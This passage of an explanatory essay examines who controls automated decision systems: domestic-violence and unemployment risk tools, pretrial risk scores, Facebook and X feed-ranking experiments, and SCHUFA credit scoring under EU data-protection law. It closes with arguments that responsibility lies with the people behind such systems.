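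Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, the New York Times found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This does not show that officers would have done better alone. Even an accurate system will miss some victims if it gives low ratings to a very large number of women. The ministry's data also show more repeat violence among women rated at low risk (14 per cent) than at negligible risk (8 per cent).

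Polish job centres used a system with even less room for disagreement between 2014 and 2019. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, it scored each interview answer from 0 to 8 and sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The research institute HIIG reports that 2 per cent of people fell into the first profile, 65 per cent into the second and 33 per cent into the third. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide this list from clients so that clients could not game the result. Counsellors therefore had some influence when they matched a person's reply to one of the options, much like Australia's aged care assessors.

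### Why judges depart from the score more often

Workload explains some of the difference. Career counsellors in Poland were each responsible for an average of 863 clients in 2014, according to the OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services*. In Spain, officers raise the risk level even less often when they feel overworked, according to an audit text that the AI Incident Database reproduces. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because the bail hearings Angelova and colleagues studied generally lasted less than five minutes, and those judges still overrode almost a fifth of recommendations.

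Status and the need to justify an override probably matter more. Judges are used to deciding for themselves, while police officers and counsellors answer to superiors. The mid-Atlantic city allows a rough comparison within one system. Pretrial officers there could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval, and they did so in about 8 per cent of cases. Judges could depart from the same algorithm for any reason, and did so more than twice as often. The officers' narrower grounds and the need for approval may each account for some of the gap.

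Fear of blame can push a judge towards either release or detention. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have. A low score gives them some protection from blame if they make that mistake, and Albright's results fit this idea, while a high score exposes them to more. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The algorithm had not changed, but judges had more to fear from ignoring it. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly after the election, and there was little change in defendants' misconduct.

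### A score's power over defendants and judges

In the two PSA trials, the score changed roughly one decision in 17. It has more influence over people near a cutoff and very little over those whom a judge would jail or release anyway. Judges can override it freely and often do, so it does not constrain the institution the way Australia's aged care tool does.

Defendants have little chance to contest a score before the judge decides. A defence lawyer can check the PSA's arithmetic, but the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided before the hearing, and in Utah there was no hearing at which to object. A later judge may change the decision, but the defendant may already have spent time in jail. VioGén's developers have not disclosed its formula, and an audit by Eticas found that only 35 per cent of women knew their risk score. Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on 31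 interviews, according to an elDiario.es report in the AI Incident Database. In Poland, unemployed people could not challenge the computer's decision or demand that a person intervene, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

Officials do, in practice, control the software, since they can rewrite a matrix or withdraw a tool, but they don't control the judges. Kentucky's legislators wanted more people released and got only part of what they wanted, for only a few years. Stevenson and Doleac expect risk scores to remain a poor way to carry out policy unless judges face a real penalty for departing from them. Such a penalty would transfer power to the officials who write the recommendations, not to the formula.

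Better software might not predict much better. The mid-Atlantic city's simple points system performed almost as well as a more complex model of the kind Kleinberg used. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model for Virginia, and even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. When Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a large language model in place of the Dane County judge, it did worse. Language models have improved greatly since that 2024 test, and a current one might detect in a case file what the best 10 per cent of judges notice. But it would still have to treat a defendant's youth as either a sign of danger or a reason for mercy, and nobody can determine which is right from records of past arrests.

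## Ranking systems that decide what billions of people see

Whenever someone opens Facebook, X or TikTok, software selects and orders the posts they see. A judge can ignore a risk score, but feeds are generated far too often for staff to review them before users see them. This was one of Domingos's milder examples, and a single ranking rarely does anyone much harm, but the scale is reason to take it seriously. In 2021 Facebook had nearly three billion users, who spent most of their time there on its News Feed, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

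### How a feed puts posts in order

Details vary between platforms, but a typical feed works roughly like this:

1. The software collects candidate posts, from accounts the reader follows and often from others too.
2. Learned models estimate how likely this reader is to click on each post, like it, comment on it or share it.
3. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
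4. The software sorts the posts by their totals and shows the highest first.

The probabilities come from data on past behaviour, but people can set the weights in step 3 by hand, so a feed may combine learned models with a written rule.

Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a share 5, and the company is deciding how much a comment should count. A reader has two candidate posts (the percentages are invented):

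| | Photo of a friend's baby | Article attacking the reader's party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a share | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 3% |
| Total if a comment is worth 1 point | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.26 | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.18 |
| Total if a comment is worth 30 points | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.55 | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.05 |

The reader sees the baby post first when comments have the low weight and the article first when they have the high weight. The two posts tie when a comment is worth 5 points. Her tastes don't change, and the predictions may be perfectly accurate. The order changed because someone at the company decided that comments matter more.

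### Facebook rewards comments

In late 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told his engineers to design changes to the ranking, according to Mother Jones (2020). Critics were blaming the company for spreading political disinformation, and users were commenting, liking and sharing less. In January 2018 he announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family over passive viewing, which he said was worse for people's well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to the internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained, Facebook also had a commercial motive, to stop the decline in comments and original posts.

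Facebook measured its success with a point system. A like earned 1 point, a reaction (such as an angry face) or a share without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The weights in the live ranking formula may have differed from these. The ranking also included "downstream MSI", which moved a post up if the software predicted that people further along a chain of shares would comment on it or share it.

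A comment is only a proxy for a meaningful interaction, because people also comment to insult each other. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its articles on animals and self-care. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

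Political parties told Facebook much the same. Two of its researchers wrote in an internal report in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. The team attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

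Facebook could change what these organisations published because they depended on it for an audience, even though it had no authority over them. In Reuters Institute interviews, news organisations called Facebook the most important social media platform for publishers, despite their frustrations with it.

The documents are good evidence that publishers and parties believed the ranking had changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence that it had. The Polish figure is a single unnamed party's estimate of its own output, and a party that has decided to attack its rivals more often may want to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed also had reasons to object, because its traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. Outside data are also ambiguous. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated Facebook about 14 months after the change, but noted that this might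 have happened anyway. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that researchers found Republican groups in the United States had gained from late 2018 onwards, but said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

Facebook's own staff had better data, and a team of its data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on shared material was amplifying angry voices. The company also tested a weaker version of downstream MSI on posts about health and civic matters, and false content spread less. This test is stronger evidence than any complaint because staff changed the formula and observed the result, but it measured the spread of false posts, not what political parties chose to write.

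### Switching the algorithm off

The largest project on how feeds affect readers was a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, for three months, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

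On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut the share of uncivil content by almost half, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). People also spent much less time on both Facebook and Instagram. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement over issues, or hostility towards supporters of the other party (affective polarization).

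Two related experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a group of them. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. The other experiment removed all shared posts from Facebook users' feeds. Those users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change either.

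Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the work rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

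In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the News Feed around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the algorithmic feed it compared with the chronological feed changed partway through, which the published study did not mention. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi's team found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during this period.

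Guess and colleagues found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If Meta's emergency measures had lowered the algorithmic figure by 24 per cent throughout, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent (0.59 / 0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment. Meta said it had been open about the changes, but Wagner told the journal Science that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News.

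The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, although an experiment that used the pre-election algorithm for comparison might have had a different result. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of internal documents, raised another objection. She told Stars and Stripes (2023) that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would fill a chronological feed with problematic posts.

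### Moving hostile posts and switching the algorithm on

Switching off a whole algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of certain political posts. They recruited 1,256 Americans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's help. A large language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and the extension moved posts that showed at least four.

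The experiment lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. In one trial, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91 per cent. In a parallel trial, it inserted such posts at random positions and raised exposure by 23 per cent. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.48 points colder. The researchers equate each shift with at least three years of change in American partisan feeling.

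Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of removing hostile posts could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the reported figure. The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. All the participants supported one of the two main parties and used X on a computer, and at least 5 per cent of the posts in their feeds were political.

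The 2020 project had tested only what happens when people who are used to an algorithm lose it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions. In the summer of 2023, independently of X, they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with similar users who did not have to switch:

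| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

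The last row suggests a reason for the asymmetry. X's algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. It boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who started using the algorithm began following conservative activists and would have kept seeing their posts after switching back. If something similar happened on Facebook, people in the 2020 experiment were taken off the algorithm but still followed the accounts it had led them to.

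This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The results for switching on come from only about 1,200 people, who had all rejected X's default setting and may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

### What a few weeks can show

Randomised experiments lasting a few weeks can show how a different feed affects a particular group at a particular time. They establish that ranking strongly affects what people see and can shift some opinions, but that party loyalty is hard to change in a couple of months. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reaches a similarly modest conclusion about YouTube.

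The experiments cannot show what ten years of ranked feeds have done, because no comparable group of people spent those years without them. They also leave the rest of the platform unchanged, so someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm rewards and whose own feeds are still ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the 2020 study could not detect whether ranking influences attitudes indirectly, by changing what people write. The Polish party's negative posts would have reached both groups in such an experiment, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the posts' effect.

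Experiments can also miss small effects. Suppose a change in ranking altered one opinion in a thousand among 200 million users. That would be 200,000 opinions, enough to matter in a close election. In an experiment with 5,000 people, half in each group, the expected difference would be two or three people, too few to distinguish from chance. This is not evidence that such an effect exists.

### Lazar on go-betweens

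*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) calls feeds, search engines and online marketplaces "algorithmic intermediaries" because people use them to deal with each other. Their owners have power over users, but Lazar also describes two less direct effects. An intermediary can give some users power over others, for instance by helping a manipulative writer find a large audience. Over time, it can also reshape whole areas of life, such as politics or dating, by changing how people in them deal with each other.

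Lazar thinks this power is unusual because it is both structural and agential. Things like language and social norms have structural power. They shape what everyone can do, but nobody can change them at will. Agential power is the kind held by a go-between such as a matchmaker, who watches two particular people and adapts to them in pursuit of a goal. A feed reaches as many people as a language does and adapts to each of them as a matchmaker would. One executive can also change it for everyone. Lazar's example is Zuckerberg's decision to alter the News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts.

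Responsibility is much easier to assign for a ranking formula than for the biases in a language, because it is fairly easy to find out who approved the formula. Lazar adds that even when an advanced system exercises power itself, people also exercise power through it.

### Who controls the feed

Facebook's leaders could change the News Feed, but they had more difficulty predicting the results. They revised it in 2018, and in 2020 they made dozens of emergency changes within weeks and later withdrew them. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the 2018 change might backfire. Gizmodo, which published internal documents on ranking, described a system that very few people seemed to understand.

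The effect of even a simple change to a ranking system is hard to predict. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed on X and found that the feed reduced reposting on average but increased engagement in about a third of the months.

Failing to foresee a result is a weaker excuse once someone has reported it. By April 2019, Facebook's researchers had described what the parties were doing. In 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the limits on downstream MSI beyond health and civic posts. Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but by her account he would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions Facebook was counting. From then on, he had effective control in both senses, because he could see the problem and had a way to reduce it.

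Elon Musk, X's owner, has similar control. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same Twitter users at the same moment. The algorithm concentrated attention on fewer accounts, and Musk's account benefited disproportionately. This doesn't prove he arranged it, because a formula that rewards engagement tends to favour an account that provokes a lot of it. Gauthier and colleagues also note that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts before he bought the company.

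Staff can write exceptions for whole categories of posts, but they do not override individual readers' feeds. Readers on X can choose the chronological feed, but 76 per cent of Gauthier's participants had been using the algorithmic default. Readers and publishers have little chance to contest a ranking, because nobody tells them that the software has placed a post low or why. Peretti could email a senior official, and Republican leaders got a meeting with Facebook executives in June 2018, but a small local news site had no such access. Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023, which helped outsiders audit the system, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), but publishing the code did not give anyone a right to a different result.

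Better predictions would probably not have prevented the trouble at Facebook. In the example of the baby and the article, a more accurate model would only have assigned a higher probability to the article attracting comments. Facebook needed a better measure of success, and its own tests suggest that it could have reduced the spread of false posts with the software it already had.

More capable AI makes new measures possible. The language model in Piccardi's experiment could distinguish hostile political posts from ordinary ones, which counting comments cannot do. Moving hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X. However, participants whose feeds were changed this way shared 0.46 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group. Chance could explain that difference, but if it is real, moving hostile posts down would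 probably fail the test Zuckerberg set in 2020.

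## Credit scores and the European ruling on who makes the decision

A publisher whose posts are ranked low in a feed can rarely find out why. People in the European Union who are refused a loan because of a credit score have stronger rights, but those rights depend on whether the bank or the agency that calculated the score made the decision. The EU's highest court had to settle this question in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, a private company with data on more than 68 million people. According to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*, few people in Germany get a mortgage, a flat or a phone contract without a SCHUFA check.

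### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if three conditions hold:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do.
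- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. In each case, the person must at least be able to have a human step in, give their side and contest the decision.

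Article 22 applies however simple the software is, so it could cover a calculation like Robodebt's as easily as a neural network. The article's weakness is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank could have an employee sign every refusal and then claim that a person had decided.

### A refused loan and two companies

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court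 of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be a decision.

In December 2023 the court ruled that it could. Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), an agency that produces a score automatically makes an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The judges went through the three conditions in turn:

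1. "Decision" is a broad term, and it can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produces the score automatically, and everyone agreed that this was profiling.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low, so the score affects the applicant significantly.

This reasoning largely resolves the problem of the employee's signature. If the only decision were the bank's, a signature might be enough to take it outside Article 22. But if the agency makes a decision when it produces the score, the signature makes no difference unless the bank's staff actually depart from the score.

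The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig describes how banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that the decision was the bank's.

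After the judgment, agencies like SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the law regulated only the use of scores, not their production.

### What a company must explain

The second important case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Her credit score was good, but the company based its refusal on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

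The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). It does not have to disclose the algorithm, and giving the person a complex formula would not be enough. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, a guide for consumers, explains that it can help to show how different data would have changed the result. The invented loan applicant described earlier could learn that she would have got the loan without her two missed payments, and then check whether she had really missed them. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs the secret against her rights.

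### One lender refuses 98 per cent, another 60

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications with scores just below their threshold, and one refuses 980 while the other refuses 600. The SCHUFA ruling plainly covers the first lender, whose 98 per cent refusal rate fits the Wiesbaden court's "almost all cases". Whether it covers the second is uncertain, because the ruling set no minimum percentage. The second lender's staff accept 400 applicants despite their low scores, so the score alone does not decide the outcome, but staff may still draw strongly on it.

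The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of the score's influence. It helps to compare these applicants with people just above the threshold, who are otherwise much the same (all the numbers are invented):

| | Refused just below the threshold | Refused just above it | Refusals due to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that refuses 98% | 980 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | about 880 |
| Lender that refuses 60%, relying on the score | 600 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | about 500 |
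| Lender that refuses 60%, mostly for other reasons | 600 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 | about 50 |

With a slightly better score, five out of six refused applicants in the middle row would have got the loan, compared with only one in 12 in the last row. A court that looked only at the 60 per cent would treat these lenders alike, despite this difference in how often the score is decisive.

German appeal courts have interpreted the standard narrowly. In 2025 a court in Nuremberg held that it was not enough that a score might have had some influence, according to *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). That would probably exclude the lender in the last row. OLG Bamberg took a stricter position in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), holding that Article 22 applies only if the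 automated decision takes legal effect directly, without anyone else stepping in on their own responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA ruling, because even the lender that refuses 98 per cent might avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has stayed closer to the European test and asks whether the score largely guided what the other company did.

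### How a refused applicant can prove it

A refused applicant can't see a bank's refusal rates or internal files, which makes it hard to prove that a credit score was decisive. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this easier to prove. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and an appeal court in Dresden had ordered it to tell them how it weighted its criteria. The federal court overturned those judgments and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not checked whether the scores had been decisive for any contract.

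Claimants must still prove that a score was decisive, but the court presumes it was if they show that SCHUFA sent it to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards, according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). SCHUFA can try to rebut this presumption. Applicants refused by either of the invented lenders would benefit from it, though SCHUFA could presumably point to the 400 low scorers whom the more lenient lender accepted.

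The court also found SCHUFA's 2023 answers inadequate. They consisted of a table of scores, ratings and probabilities, with a reference to further information online, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people get the full explanation only after losing the loan or the flat. A new German law, in force since 20 November 2026, may change this. The text is in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). It uses the exception for national laws and covers both producing and using scores, which was the gap that had troubled the Wiesbaden court. In return for this permission:

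- Scores may not use a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank account movements, or sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health.
- On request, whoever produces a score must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential criteria, how much the score can tell a lender, and who received it.
- A person can contest a decision that rests on a score, give their own side and have a human decide.

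Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that this explanation does not depend on whether the person has been harmed. Hubrig expects the old threshold to survive because the law follows the GDPR closely. The law's wording favours Reuters' reading, since the duty to explain applies to anyone who produces such scores and it does not mention a refusal.

### SCHUFA's simpler score

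SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria, down from about 250 that the company kept secret, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score*. The new criteria include payment problems and the age of the person's oldest credit card. People can add up the points themselves, much as a defence lawyer can check the score that American courts use before trial. For the first time, consumers and companies see the same number. But SCHUFA will keep some of its old industry scores until the end of 2028, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules*.

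Some people received a worse rating even though their finances had not changed. One man told a consumer advice centre in Bavaria that the change was neither transparent nor justified, according to the consumer federation vzbv (2026). These individual complaints show how much a person's credit standing can depend on the choice of formula, but not how often ratings drop this way or which score predicts default better.

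Even with a transparent formula, an agency may not disclose everything it does with people's data. In July 2026 journalists reported that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records, used them to develop its models, and did not mention them when people asked for their data. SCHUFA said it needed the records to develop its scores scientifically. In October it promised to include them in its answers to such requests.

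### Changes to European law

The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology rules. The article would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). A company could also have treated automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have decided instead. The member states' governments left this change out of their first compromise draft, dated February 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They were still negotiating the GDPR amendments in late April, and German judges were still applying the SCHUFA ruling in October.

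The part of the package that amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect in July 2026. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones these duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

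| Type of system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before these dates | Only after a significant change in their design |
| Such systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

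The exemption for existing systems could matter a lot for credit. If SCHUFA's new score counts as high-risk AI at all, it came into use early enough to avoid these duties until someone significantly redesigns it. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A programme like Robodebt could therefore fall outside the AI Act, which leaves Article 22 as the more important protection against very simple systems.

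### The case for simple scores

Lenders can reply that scores help many of the people these laws are meant to protect. The invented lender from earlier earns $250 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default. If 300 of 1,000 applicants would default and the lender cannot tell which, lending to everyone would lose it $125,000, so it lends to nobody. If a crude score divides the applicants into two groups of 500, with 50 future defaulters in one and 250 in the other, the lender can lend to the safer group and earn $62,500, and 500 people get loans they would otherwise have been refused.

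Identical applications also get the same score, whereas loan officers may differ from one another as much as the Houston magistrates did. But 250 of the people refused in this example would have repaid. If every lender buys the same score, those 250 will have trouble borrowing anywhere.

This is a good argument for allowing scores, but a weaker one against explaining them or letting a human review a refusal, since a lender can do both and still use the score. It is stronger against the bans on certain data, because someone with no credit history but years of punctual rent payments might benefit from a score that used bank account movements. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the absolute ban on address data, among other things, and argued that the law did not provide legal certainty. Addresses may well improve predictions, but they can also be a proxy for ethnicity, which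 is why Amsterdam kept postcodes out of its welfare model.

### Who controls a credit refusal

A credit score affects what happens to people when lenders treat a low score as a refusal. Bank staff can usually override it, but the Wiesbaden court found that they almost never do. This may be partly because the score predicts default well. The new right to a human decision will help only if the reviewer has the authority and information to disagree with the score.

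Contesting a score in time is still difficult. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to answer a request for information, and by then a landlord will have found another tenant. OQ complained to the commissioner in 2018 and waited more than five years for the European ruling. The four Germans who asked about their scores in 2023 must now return to the court in Dresden.

SCHUFA's managers control the scoring formula, which they replaced in 2026, and each lender controls its own threshold. People therefore have effective control at both companies, but either company could blame the other for a refusal. The European ruling makes it harder to shift the blame because it treats SCHUFA's score as a decision in its own right, and that decision legally belongs to SCHUFA rather than to its software.

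A more capable system might have detected that CK could afford €10 a month. But SCHUFA responded to the demand for explanations by cutting its criteria from about 250 to 12, the opposite of the remedy Domingos proposed. Although the simpler score may predict default less accurately, a refused applicant has a much better chance of finding a mistake in it.

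## The argument that the power belongs to the people behind the system

The European court attributed SCHUFA's credit score to the company, and many writers would treat every automated decision system the same way. They argue that the power belongs to the people who bought, designed and kept the software, and that talk of machines in charge only helps those people avoid blame.

### A program with no aims

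A program like the one used in Robodebt has no aims and fails Lazar's test for holding power. Any power it seems to have therefore belongs to the people who chose its formula and kept it in use.

Software can also give a few people more power than anyone had before. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts. People could once influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the chief executive of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. This probably exaggerates the executive's influence, since judges often ignore risk scores, but the argument would hold for a tool whose scores staff had to follow.

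Balch (2024) argues in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* that the power lies with large technology companies, which fund the research, own the hardware and maintain the main software libraries, so making one algorithm fairer leaves their dominance intact. This argument fits social media better than welfare, because a government department can divide an annual salary by 26 without a technology company's help.

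Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who runs an AI evaluation company, calls it "moral outsourcing" when people blame technology for human decisions. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, she said that "AI isn't doing anything" and that people are to blame for layoffs and refused medical cover. She argues this partly for a practical reason, which is that people feel helpless if they believe something bigger and smarter has descended on them, but can hold a company to account if they believe it built something broken. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more people humanise these systems, the more easily their makers can avoid responsibility.

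This is a good objection to saying that computers have "taken over the world". But showing that people are responsible for a system doesn't show that anyone still controls it. Someone who lights a campfire in a dry forest is to blame for the wildfire that follows, even though she cannot control it.

### Who gets the blame

When an automated system fails, the blame sometimes falls on the worker closest to it rather than on the system or the people who chose it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The worker takes the blame despite having little control over the system, and the system keeps its reputation.

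One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began and had kept the reactor running.

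Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the system blamed the officers. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, and the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

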